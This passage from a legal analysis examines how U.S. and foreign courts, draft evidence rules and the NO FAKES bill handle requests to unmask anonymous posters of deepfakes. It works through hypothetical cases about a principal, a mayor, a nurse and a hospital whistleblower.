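*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the committee's draft Rule 901(c) for such disputes. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to present evidence sufficient to support that finding. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at the second stage, because a good fake can fool a person who was there.

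The draft would not stop the principal from showing the video to a court because, according to Brinsa, it would not apply to a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. If the poster offered the video as proof that she really said the words, the principal would have to make the first showing. The draft note rules out "a broad claim of 'deepfake'", but it does not say whether a detailed sworn denial would be enough.

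Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the record of who held the file
- glitches in the sound or its synchronization
- known use of AI tools by the party offering the item
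- independent evidence that contradicts it

A judge deciding whether to unmask an anonymous speaker could use the same list, but with care. Someone who wants to stay anonymous has good reasons to strip the metadata and withhold the original, so missing metadata or a missing original does little to show whether the recording is real.

Another draft, Rule 707, would cover output acknowledged to come from AI, including a deepfake detector's result. A party offering such output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A screenshot of a detector's score would probably not meet this standard. The draft would apply only at trial, but a judge deciding whether to unmask an anonymous poster has the same reason to distrust an unexplained score.

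Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided to study both further. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rulemaking project.

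The committee's main reason for waiting on Rule 901(c) is that courts have seen few such disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 931 replied. Fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those judges had seen it happen only once. Brinsa points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Someone was indicted in a federal court in Texas on the basis of fabricated audiovisual material from an informant, though nobody has established that AI produced it. The rule-makers learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

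Some scholars want bigger changes. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed having judges decide authenticity instead of juries, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. A judge deciding whether to unmask an anonymous speaker already rules without a jury, and the Florida State results suggest that judges are no better at spotting fakes than anyone else. The Florida State researchers would require a challenger to give a specific, articulable reason to suspect AI, and the other side would then have to prove authenticity. The researchers also want courts to routinely consult technical screening, provenance data, the file's history and experts, without treating any one of these as decisive.

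### When viewers take a clip as fact

Cahill and Krinsky lost because judges thought no reasonable reader would take the posts literally. Readers can recognize exaggeration in written posts from the tone and setting, but a realistic video may lack those cues. If viewers can't tell that footage is synthetic by looking at it, the judge has to rely on what happens in the clip, how the poster labeled it, and what else the account posts.

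A clip can also convey a factual claim even if no one believes the footage is real. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reported on an AI video that showed Furman as a maniacal Nazi who had sentenced a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican". Hardly anyone would think the scene was real, but some viewers might still believe that he had punished a man for his politics. A court could treat that as a factual accusation or as a crude opinion about his motives, and American judges usually resolve doubts about political insults in the speaker's favor.

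A plaintiff can support her reading of the clip with affidavits from people who believed it and with comments under the post, but this evidence has to concern the version the defendant posted. If a stranger reposted a satirist's video without its label, the fact that viewers believed the repost is poor evidence against the satirist.

### Fault

A person who makes a deepfake knows that the scene never happened, so the fake itself is evidence that somebody knew the truth. This seems to answer Steele's point in *Cahill* that a plaintiff can hardly prove actual malice without knowing who the speaker is.

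Whoever made a synthetic video knew it was fabricated, but the account holder who posted it may have found it in a group chat and believed it. The inference that the poster knew is strongest against the earliest known upload, especially if the account was new or posted several versions. Knowledge of fabrication is also weak evidence of fault against satirists, who always know that their scenes are invented. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), which concerned a newspaper's mock report that a judge had jailed a six-year-old over a book report, the Texas Supreme Court asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that people could reasonably read the article as stating actual facts. Courts could sensibly ask the same about synthetic video.

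Reposters who believed the video need more protection than *Cahill* gives them. The exception for public figures in that case put at most a few commenters at risk of being named. Thousands of people may honestly believe and repost a viral fake of a mayor, many of them adding their own angry captions, which Section 230 doesn't protect. A judge applying *Cahill* could refuse disclosure without some sign that the particular account holder knew the video was fake.

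### Claims that do not depend on falsity

Under a typical statute, a victim of sexual deepfakes must show that the image depicts her, that the defendant disclosed it and that she didn't consent. She can support most of this with a copy of the post and her own affidavit. She doesn't need a forensic expert, because the image is unlawful even if it's labeled as fake. *Dendrite* requires a plaintiff to identify the exact statements at issue, but for an image, the web address and a copy filed under seal would serve the same purpose.

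The difficulty is more often legal than factual. A plaintiff who relies on section 6851 may have to persuade the judge that it covers forgeries at all. That question is unsettled, and the judge may have to decide it without hearing the other side. A wrong ruling could end the plaintiff's case before she has identified a defendant.

Likeness claims, by contrast, can be too easy to support. Defamation law protects speech through the elements a plaintiff must prove, such as falsity and fault. Appropriation law mostly protects it through defenses, such as that the use was newsworthy or that the defendant turned the likeness into something new. A prima facie test covers only the plaintiff's side, so it can miss those defenses. A mayor could sue an anonymous satirist for appropriation and learn the satirist's name without showing that anyone was deceived. Judges could require the plaintiff to answer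 the obvious defenses first, as the judge did with fair use in the TikTok creator's copyright case.

### Four cases

In the first example, an anonymous account posts a realistic nude image of a nurse with a caption saying that AI made it. If she sues only for defamation, the caption could keep her from unmasking the poster under either *Dendrite* or *Cahill*. If she also sues under a state deepfake statute or for emotional distress, she should meet both tests. The *Dendrite* balancing step adds little, since the poster has only a slight interest in sharing such an image anonymously.

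The kind of public notice called for in *Dendrite* could hurt the person impersonated by sending more people to the image and prompting the poster to destroy evidence. It would be better for the platform to preserve the records first and then notify the account holder privately.

In the second case, the principal files a transcript of the words in the video, her sworn denial and some independent support for it. Dendrite lost its case because it couldn't show harm, so she should add letters from angry parents and any record that the school suspended her. Under both tests, she should be able to learn who runs the first account. The results could differ if the judge considers her a public official, because *Dendrite*, read literally, makes no exception for actual malice. She would then have to argue that whoever first posted the fabrication probably knew it was fake. Both tests should protect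 the three reposters if they only shared the video. She could still seek their names as witnesses, but she would have to satisfy something like the *2TheMart* test.

In the third case, an account called "City Hall Follies" posts an AI video of a mayor swimming in a pool of banknotes while singing about parking fines, with a caption calling it an AI parody. She loses under both tests because no reasonable viewer would think it happened. Suppose instead that the video shows her calmly announcing that she will close the library to pay for a new office, and the word "AI" appears in small type in the account's profile. She can find residents who believed it, and she can swear that she never said it. Because *Cahill* postpones the question of actual malice, a judge who applies it mechanically could unmask the satirist. Under *Dendrite*, the judge could still refuse after weighing the weak evidence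 that anyone meant to deceive against the value of political satire.

In the fourth case, a hospital employee secretly records a manager telling staff to alter patient records and posts the audio anonymously. The manager swears the recording is an AI clone of his voice and subpoenas the platform. In the court filings, his case looks just like the principal's.

Under *Cahill*, he would probably get the employee's name. A plaintiff survives summary judgment if the evidence conflicts on a point that matters, so his affidavit may be enough even if the employee anonymously files one contradicting it. *Dendrite* protects the employee a little better because the judge can consider the risk that the hospital will retaliate, but an affidavit that looks strong also weighs in the plaintiff's favor. The employee can't easily rebut it without being identified, since the original file may identify the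 phone that made it, and a description of the meeting may narrow the suspects to the few people who attended.

| Case | *Dendrite* | *Cahill* | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual fake of a private person | Disclosure | Disclosure | Wrong claim pleaded, or public notice that spreads the image |
| Principal | Disclosure for the first account | Same | Naming reposters who believed the video |
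| Labeled satire of a mayor | No disclosure | No disclosure if plainly absurd; doubtful if realistic | Treating viewers' confusion as proof of deceit |
| Genuine recording called fake | Doubtful | Probably disclosure | Rewarding a false affidavit |

Convincing fakes make false claims that real media is fake more believable, a problem known as the liar's dividend. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance that warns Canadian judges about such claims. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

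American courts have also resisted unsupported claims that evidence is fake. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a general demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a judge set aside a judgment for the defendant because its lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In all these cases, the side relying on the evidence was in court and could defend it, but the hospital employee may never hear about the subpoena or may be unable to afford a lawyer.

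A judge who suspects that the recording is genuine could ask the manager for more than a denial, including whether the meeting took place, who else was there, and what they say happened. The employee's lawyer could give the original file to a neutral expert under a court order that keeps the phone's details from the hospital. If the judge still can't decide, disclosing the employee's name only to the manager's outside lawyers would reduce the damage from a mistake. None of this would help the employee much if the hospital sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement, as Immunomedics did with its poster, because that claim doesn't require the recording to be false.

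### Whether to change the tests

Public Citizen and EFF have defended strict tests for anonymous text, and the case for keeping them is fairly strong for synthetic media too. Most real victims have the evidence that the tests require. The principal, for example, can offer evidence of falsity more easily than someone accused of theft in a blog post. A weaker test would therefore help genuine victims less than it would help the hospital manager, who has little evidence beyond a false denial. The tests would still need some changes, including private notice and some corroboration when a plaintiff claims that a recording is fake.

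Another option is a lower bar for unmasking people who anonymously post intimate imagery. In a 2014 article on criminalizing "revenge porn", law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks argued that such images concern purely private matters and so receive less First Amendment protection. They were writing about criminal law, and mostly about real images, but their reasoning extends to unmasking. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, treating it partly as a privacy regulation and reviewing it less strictly than most limits on speech. Courts already adjust unmasking tests for copyright claims and commercial speech.

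Under a lower standard, a victim might need only a sealed copy of the image and a sworn statement that it shows her and that she didn't consent. The judge could then rule within days, without balancing or a full legal argument. The main advantage is speed, because login records can disappear quickly.

The nurse would probably win under the existing tests, so a lower bar would mostly save her time and legal fees, but those can decide whether someone sues at all. A lower bar could also be abused, for example by a violent man who claims that an image shows him in order to find a former partner's new account. Crude sexual satire of politicians might also qualify, so the rule should probably exclude images on matters of public concern, as section 6851 does.

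Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025), in *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*, propose changing what platforms know about their users and leaving the unmasking tests as they are. They argue that the law protects all anonymous accounts equally, while platforms give some far more influence than others. They want governments to require platforms to score each account's reach from figures such as followers, views and shares, and to assign the account to one of three tiers.

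- Accounts in the first tier could remain fully pseudonymous.
- In the second, the platform would privately verify the user's government identity, delay posts for a short time and keep a tamper-proof log. It would not publish the user's name.
- The third tier, for accounts with mass audiences, would add independent fact-checking and provenance watermarks before the platform promoted a post.

One viral post would move an account up a tier. The paper gives no firm thresholds and leaves the formula for later work.

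The proposal addresses a weakness in the tracing process, because a plaintiff can pass every test and still receive only a disposable email address and a VPN's IP address. If the platform had a verified name, her court order would identify a defendant. Khachaturov and colleagues cite Reddit as evidence that people would accept the system. Smaller Reddit communities may require about 50 points of "karma", a score based on other users' votes, while the largest often require more than 1,000. Moderators of one interview forum check hosts' identities privately and let them keep their pseudonyms. These practices show that users tolerate more checks as audiences grow, although karma scores don't identify users.

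The tiers probably would not have helped the principal. The account that posted her video may have been new, with few followers, in which case it would have moved up a tier only after the video spread. The platform could then demand identification, but the damage would be done and the poster could abandon the account. A sexual fake shared in a group of 30 classmates would never leave the first tier. The system would work best against established accounts that have something to lose, which are often easier to trace already.

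The ID requirement would also apply to the hospital employee, who would have to show the platform a government ID or stop posting if the recording went viral. The manager could then use his false affidavit to seek the employee's name from the platform, and a leak or hack could expose it without a court order. Khachaturov and colleagues propose encryption, access logs, limits on how long platforms keep the data, and judicial oversight of disclosure. These safeguards would reduce the danger from leaks, but they would not fix an unmasking test that accepts the manager's word.

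The American version of the plan would let platforms keep full Section 230 protection only if they adopted the tiers. Khachaturov and colleagues argue that this condition could survive a constitutional challenge because it depends on reach rather than on what anyone says. Opponents would cite *McIntyre*, but supporters could answer that Ohio required names on the leaflets themselves, whereas a platform would keep them private. That difference is significant, but the tiers would still make people identify themselves before anyone has accused them of anything, and an American court would probably demand strong evidence that a narrower rule wouldn't work.

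## Subpoenas issued by a court clerk and the NO FAKES bill

A judge applies the tests for unmasking an anonymous defamation defendant. Since Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, copyright owners have been able to unmask alleged infringers without a judge's approval. Under section 512(h), a court clerk signs the subpoena if the paperwork is complete. The NO FAKES bill, which was before the Senate in 2026, would give a similar power to anyone whose face or voice appears in an unauthorized deepfake.

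### How section 512(h) works

A copyright owner doesn't have to sue anyone first. They file three documents with the clerk of a federal district court:

- a copy of a takedown notice, which identifies the copied work and the infringing material and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized
- the proposed subpoena
- a sworn declaration that they want the person's identity only to protect their copyright

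If the documents are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena, which orders the service to identify the alleged infringer. Law professor Eric Goldman (2021), in *Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers*, called this expedited process a "historical anachronism" that does little for the privacy of the accused. He also noted that courts rarely write opinions about these subpoenas because services usually comply automatically. That makes it hard to know how often people use them against critics instead of pirates.

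The principal could use section 512(h) today only if the video copied a photograph or footage whose copyright she owned. If the video's maker took her image from the school's website, the copyright probably belongs to the photographer or the school.

### The cases that limited it

In July 2002 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade group, served one of these subpoenas on Verizon to get the name of a customer who was offering about 800 sound files through file-sharing software. Verizon refused, lost before a trial judge, and won on appeal.

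The appeals court in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc* (Ginsburg, 2003) based its decision on the takedown notice. The notice has to identify material that the provider can remove or block, but the songs in this case were on the customer's own computer and Verizon only carried the traffic. The RIAA argued that Verizon could cancel the customer's account, but the court considered that a different remedy. A clerk can therefore issue a section 512(h) subpoena only to a company that stores the material. The court did not decide Verizon's other argument, that section 512(h) violates the First Amendment. By then the RIAA had sent letters to several hundred people and sued them.

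A second appeals court adopted the same limit in 2005, in a dispute between the RIAA and the cable company Charter, and told the RIAA to return the customer information it had received. The dissenting judge in *United States v. Charter Communications, Inc.* found no such limit in the statute and read it as letting copyright owners act quickly to avoid further losses. The majority also suggested, without deciding, that Congress may intrude on the power of the courts when it compels a clerk to issue a subpoena and no judge has a case to decide.

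These rulings make it harder to trace an anonymous poster. The platform may have only an email address and an IP address, and a section 512(h) subpoena can't compel the internet provider to supply the subscriber's name.

### The subpoena to Twitter

In October 2020 the anonymous Twitter account @CallMeMoneyBags, which had at most about 400 followers, posted six tweets about Brian Sheth, a private-equity billionaire. Each included a photograph of a woman, and many hinted at an affair. Within days a company, Bayside Advisory, told Twitter that it owned the copyright in all six photographs. Bayside registered the copyrights four days later and then obtained a section 512(h) subpoena for the user's identity. Twitter removed the photographs, left the text up and refused to name the user.

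A magistrate judge ordered Twitter to comply. On review, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quashed the subpoena in *In re DMCA § 512(h) Subpoena to Twitter, Inc.* (2022). He applied a test much like the one in *Dendrite*, including the balancing step, and rejected all three of Bayside's objections.

Bayside first argued that the court had nothing to review, because section 512(h) requires a service to disclose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Chhabria relied on paragraph (h)(6), which applies the ordinary federal rules on subpoenas as far as practicable. Those rules require a judge to quash a subpoena for protected information. Chhabria thought Bayside's reading would raise serious constitutional concerns, since a speaker can't usefully defend their anonymity after losing it.

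Bayside also argued that copyright law already protects speech through fair use, so separate balancing was unnecessary. A 2020 ruling in the same district, on a subpoena to Reddit, had accepted that argument. Chhabria responded with a hypothetical about a blogger who has written hundreds of posts attacking a powerful politician and uses one photograph that the politician owns. Even if that one use infringes copyright, disclosing the blogger's identity would also reveal who wrote all the other posts.

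The third objection was that the user had not appeared in court. Chhabria held that Twitter could assert the user's rights, because lawyers are expensive and a frightened speaker may stop speaking. The account had posted nothing since the court told Twitter to notify the user.

Bayside lost on the evidence because it had not shown that the tweets fell outside fair use. It also lost on balancing, because Chhabria couldn't tell who was behind the company. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Beats Subpoena Seeking to Reveal Anonymous Troll* (2022) reported that he would have blocked the subpoena "in a heartbeat" even if the copyright claim had been viable.

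The ruling protects speakers only when someone asks a judge to review the subpoena. Goldman (2022), in *Court Quashes 512(h) Subpoena on First Amendment Grounds*, found it striking that Twitter had paid to fight for a user who never took part in the case. He thought many services would have handed over the information, or at most given the user a chance to object. The ruling also came from a single trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts.

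### The right that NO FAKES would create

The NO FAKES Act of 2026, S. 4591, is the fourth version of the proposal in roughly three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

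The committee-reported version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual, celebrity or not, a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person, showing a performance that the person did not give or that someone has materially altered. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs could renew it for up to 70, but only if they keep making public use of the voice or likeness.

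The bill would create liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public, but an ordinary person would be liable only if they knew it was an unauthorized replica or willfully avoided finding out. This would protect the reposters who believed the principal's video. The maker of an AI tool would be liable only in limited cases, such as when it designed the product primarily to copy specific people without permission, so makers of general-purpose generators would mostly be safe.

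The bill exempts uses in genuine news and sports coverage, in documentary and biographical works that don't pass as authentic recordings, and in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts fleeting uses. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit conduct. Labeling a replica as AI-generated is not a defense, although a label could help show that a clip was satire.

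### Removal and counter-notices

A person who finds a replica of themselves would send the platform a signed notice, for which an electronic signature would be enough. The notice would have to identify the material and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that no exception applies. To keep its protection from liability, the platform would have to remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, and tell both the sender and the uploader that it has done so.

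Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also remove matching copies uploaded later. They would find these with a digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. The three reposts of the principal's video were already online, so she would have to list each one. The bill lets the platform choose the fingerprinting method, and the strictest methods miss cropped or compressed copies.

The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, but the requirements are much heavier. They must sign it by hand in front of a notary and give an address, telephone number and email address. They must explain, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake, and agree to be sued in federal court and to accept the legal papers. The platform then forwards a copy to the complainant. If the complainant doesn't sue, the platform may restore the material after at least 14 days, but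 it doesn't have to.

The DMCA already requires a counter-notice to include a name, an address and consent to be sued, though it does not require notarization. Under either the DMCA or the NO FAKES bill, an anonymous speaker who contests a removal must give their identity to the person they criticized, even if no court has ordered it.

The penalty for each false notice is $25,000, or the injured party's actual losses and legal costs if those are higher. Under the bill, failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation, which deters careless complaints. But the speaker has to sue to collect, and by then the complainant may know the speaker's identity.

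### What a violation would cost

Under the NO FAKES bill, an individual who posts an unauthorized replica would owe $5,000 per work. A platform that had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules would owe $25,000 per work. One that hadn't would owe $5,000 for every display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. In each case the victim could instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits, if the total were higher. A winning plaintiff would also recover legal fees, which may persuade a lawyer to take a case worth only $5,000.

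Platforms could not rely on Section 230 for immunity, because the bill would count as an intellectual property law and Section 230 does not shield platforms from those. A platform would be safe from liability if it removed a clip after a notice, but it could be held liable for leaving the clip up if a court disagreed with that decision.

The bill reduces that risk when a platform has an objectively reasonable belief that something isn't a digital replica, because the platform would then owe only actual losses. That helps if the platform thinks a recording is genuine, but it doesn't seem to help with a realistic satirical deepfake, which is clearly a replica and is lawful only because of an exception.

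### Subsection (f) and *Dendrite*

Subsection (f) of the bill lets the person shown, their representative or, for recording artists, a record label with an exclusive contract request an identity subpoena from any federal district court clerk. They must file a copy of the takedown notice, a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration that they want the identity of an alleged violator and will use it only to protect their rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk "shall expeditiously issue and sign" the subpoena, which orders the platform to identify the poster. The requester does not have to file a lawsuit afterward.

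| Safeguard | *Dendrite* | Section 512(h) | NO FAKES, subsection (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the speaker before disclosure | Plaintiff must try, and give time to respond | None in the statute | None; the platform only has to report the removal |
| Identifying the material | Exact statements | Takedown notice | Takedown notice |
| Evidence | Support for each element of the claim | Statement of good-faith belief | Statement of good-faith belief, including that no exception applies |
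| Balancing | Yes | Only if someone objects, and some judges refuse | Not mentioned |
| Who decides | A judge, before disclosure | A clerk; a judge if someone objects | A clerk; no procedure for objecting |

Identifying the material is the only *Dendrite* step that subsection (f) clearly matches. Its evidence requirement is weaker even than Virginia's good-faith test, under which a judge at least examines the basis for the claim.

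Subsection (f) also has no equivalent of paragraph (h)(6), on which Chhabria relied. A requester could argue that Congress copied most of section 512(h) and deliberately left that paragraph out. The platform would have a decent answer, because the bill also omits the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and the First Amendment applies whether or not a statute mentions it. A court would probably find a way to hear a First Amendment objection, but someone would first have to pay a lawyer to make it. The *Charter* majority's doubt about clerks would also apply to subsection (f).

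### Three requests to the same clerk

The principal's request would be easy because her video is highly realistic, she never appeared in the scene, and nothing suggests satire. She could send the notice on the day she found the video and file for the subpoena immediately afterward, without a John Doe suit or a request for early discovery. She wouldn't need to present evidence of reputational harm or establish whether she is a public official.

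She might still not get a name. Like section 512(h), subsection (f) depends on a takedown notice, so the reasoning in *Verizon* suggests the subsection would not reach a company that only provides an internet connection. To get that company's records she would still have to sue, and a judge might apply one of the usual tests. But she would have the IP address weeks earlier, and she could bring the new claim in federal court without knowing where the poster lives.

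Suppose the mayor wants to identify "City Hall Follies" over its labeled parody of her, a request that would fail under *Dendrite* or *Cahill*. Under subsection (f), she would sign a statement that she believes in good faith that the satire exception doesn't apply, and the clerk would have no authority to disagree. Unless the platform resisted, she would have the account holder's details before anyone with legal training had watched the video. The satirist could sue her for $25,000 over the false notice if they could show she hadn't honestly considered the exception.

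The hospital employee is in more danger. The recording of the manager is genuine, so it isn't a digital replica, but the clerk has only the manager's word to go on. The manager would risk a $25,000 penalty for lying, which a hospital with altered records to hide might consider small.

### The dispute over the bill

Supporters emphasize that ordinary people have difficulty using the courts. The RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* includes a statement that the bill "mitigates costly litigation" while protecting people's voices and likenesses. At a 2025 hearing on the previous version, senators warned about harm to children as well as artists (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). The clerk's subpoena would help most with cost and speed. A person without a lawyer could probably complete the three documents and avoid a dispute as long as the one in *ZL Technologies*.

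Speed also matters because companies delete login records. That is a good reason to make a platform save the records at once, but a weaker reason to make it hand them over at once. Congress could let a clerk order the platform to preserve everything about the account, and let a judge decide on disclosure after the account holder has had a week or two to respond. The principal would lose little by waiting if the platform had already saved its records, though the internet provider might still delete its own records in the meantime.

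EFF opposed the 2025 version partly because a clerk could order disclosure without a judge's approval or any proof. It pointed out that people already use copyright subpoenas against critics who quote them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) has objected more broadly that the bill threatens lawful expression.

In the Senate, the opposition has come from Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. On September 30, 2026, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. He raised free speech concerns, including whether the bill might cover AI images like those President Trump shares or satire from sites like *The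 Onion*. Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, answered that the Senate had already held hearings and markups, and called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

Cruz told Blackburn he was happy to work with her. His reported concerns are about which replicas the bill covers, so a compromise that satisfied him could leave subsection (f) unchanged. A broader satire exception wouldn't protect an anonymous satirist from the subpoena, because the clerk would still have to accept the complainant's statement that the exception doesn't apply.

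## Identity disclosure and identity checks outside the United States

In England, Ireland, Japan and Germany, a judge reviews a claim before a platform identifies an anonymous user. Whether to require this review is part of the dispute over the NO FAKES bill in the United States. Some countries also make people prove who they are before they post, so that a name is on file if a post turns out to be unlawful.

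European human rights law gives some protection both to people who need to identify an anonymous poster and to the poster's anonymity. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual dating advert in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave no way to make the internet provider identify its customer. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. But in *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), it ruled against Austria, whose courts had ordered a newspaper to identify readers who insulted politicians in its comment section. The Austrian courts had not weighed the commenters' interest in anonymity. European countries therefore need some way to identify anonymous posters, and their judges need to do something like the balancing in *Dendrite*.

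### Norwich Pharmacal orders

The English procedure is named after the Norwich Pharmacal Company, which owned a patent on a chemical used in animal feed. Unknown importers were infringing the patent, and customs officials knew who they were. In 1973 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered the officials to hand over the names. It held that someone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, has a duty to help the victim identify the wrongdoer.

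An applicant for a Norwich Pharmacal order has to show that

- someone has at least arguably wronged her
- she needs the information to act against them
- the company she is asking was involved enough to have facilitated the wrong, and probably has the information

The judge then decides whether disclosure would be proportionate, based on factors such as the strength of the claim, other possible sources of the information and the privacy of the person the claimant wants to identify. The evidence threshold is lower than in *Cahill*. In a case described in Mills & Reeve's *Ambush marketing* (2023), Puma wanted to know who had persuaded London's transport authority to take down its adverts, and a "good arguable case" was enough. But judges refuse weak requests. In 2007 the football club Sheffield Wednesday wanted the names of fans who had criticized its management online, and the judge ordered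 disclosure only for the more serious posts.

The applicant normally pays the platform's legal costs as well as her own, though she can try to recover them from the poster later. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Totalise v Motley Fool* (2001). It also suggested that a website could tell the user about the case and pass on any objection, which protects the user less than a firm notice requirement would.

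It is less clear how far the order reaches beyond the site that hosted the post. JMW's *Unmasking anonymous trolls* describes *Davidoff v Google* (2023), in which six claimants complained of fake reviews on Trustpilot but sought the order against Google because the reviewers had used Google email accounts. Other applicants already have a suspect and need evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *CTY v Google LLC* (2026) is an April 2026 anonymity order for a woman who wants YouTube's user data to support a claim against a former partner and others.

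English courts also let people sue "persons unknown" and can order those defendants to provide information. In July 2026 a judge gave the defendants in *HSX -v- persons unknown and others* (2026) 24 hours after service to tell the claimant's solicitors what they knew of the identity and contact details covered by the order. An anonymous defendant might ignore such an order, but that would be contempt of court.

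Irish courts also use Norwich Pharmacal orders, and their decisions matter beyond Ireland because Meta and several other platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin. The Irish Times' *Denis O'Brien asks court for orders requiring Meta to give information* (2024) reported that the businessman had asked for such an order over fake adverts that used his name and image, because he wanted to sue both the advertisers and Meta. Irish judges can also refuse an order because of the risk to the speaker. In *Muwema v Facebook Ireland* (2017), a Ugandan lawyer had a claim over posts on a pseudonymous page that criticized Uganda's government. The High Court declined to unmask the author after seeing evidence that disclosure would put the author's life in danger.

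Victims can also bypass their own courts and seek disclosure in California. Newswav's *Graham Norton wins court order over Facebook deepfakes in US* reported that a federal court there ordered Meta to reveal who runs The Westminster Wire, a page that had been publishing AI-generated images of the Irish broadcaster and his husband, and invented stories such as his mother's death, every few hours. Norton probably used the foreign-evidence statute at issue in *Gliner*, a decision that has made this route easier against speakers who aren't American.

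### Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013

In England and Wales, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator a defense to a defamation claim over a post it did not write. The defense fails if a victim who can't identify the poster sends a valid notice and the operator doesn't respond as the regulations require. The operator can keep the defense by following a timetable that gives the poster a choice between taking the post down and identifying themselves to the website.

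Under those regulations, the operator has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the poster, not counting weekends and holidays. The poster then has until the end of the fifth day to reply. If the poster doesn't reply, the operator must remove the post within another 48 hours. To keep the post online, the poster must give the operator their full name and postal address and say whether the operator may pass these on. If the poster refuses to have them passed on, the victim needs a Norwich Pharmacal order to get them, but she knows that the operator has the poster's name.

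The operator doesn't have to verify the name, but it must disregard one that is obviously false. A satirist who wants to stay completely anonymous loses the post without any judge deciding whether it was defamatory. The hospital employee from the earlier example could keep the recording online by giving the platform a name, and the manager would then have to ask a court for that name. Section 5 covers only defamation, so it is little use against a sexual fake that is labeled as fake.

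### Japan's disclosure orders

Until 2022 a Japanese victim usually had to go to court twice, once to get an IP address from the platform and again to get the subscriber's name from the internet provider. Providers often deleted their logs in between. Since October 2022 one court has been able to handle both steps. It can order the platform to identify the poster's provider and send that provider the IP address, which the victim doesn't need to see. It can also order the provider to keep its records.

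The petitioner has to show that the post clearly infringed her rights. In defamation cases, courts take this to mean that nothing suggests the post was a true statement on a matter of public interest. She doesn't have to prove what the poster believed. The test resembles *Cahill*, which also makes an exception for actual malice, but she has to address possible defenses from the start.

The provider must ask the poster whether they consent to disclosure and, if not, why. But the poster isn't a party, so only the provider can challenge the order on their behalf. Whoever receives the name must not use it to harm the poster unjustly.

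The law, called the Information Distribution Platform Act since April 2025, can also be used against impersonators. Sekiguchi (2025) reported in *Tokyo court orders disclosure of data behind X accounts impersonating newswire* that the Tokyo District Court had ordered an internet provider to disclose who was behind two X accounts posing as the news service 47NEWS.

The court's own judgments give some idea of the timing. It ruled on one petition against Twitter by March 7, 2023, in a case filed that year, so the first decision took under ten weeks. Objections take much longer:

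- Tokyo District Court (January 2024) narrowed the Twitter order ten months later and split the costs equally.
- Tokyo District Court (March 2025) canceled an order against Google, over a file on Google Drive, more than 13 months after making it.
- Tokyo District Court (October 2025) took over eight months to reject a petitioner's request for more data from TikTok.
- Tokyo District Court (March 2026) took nearly six months to uphold an order against a provider.

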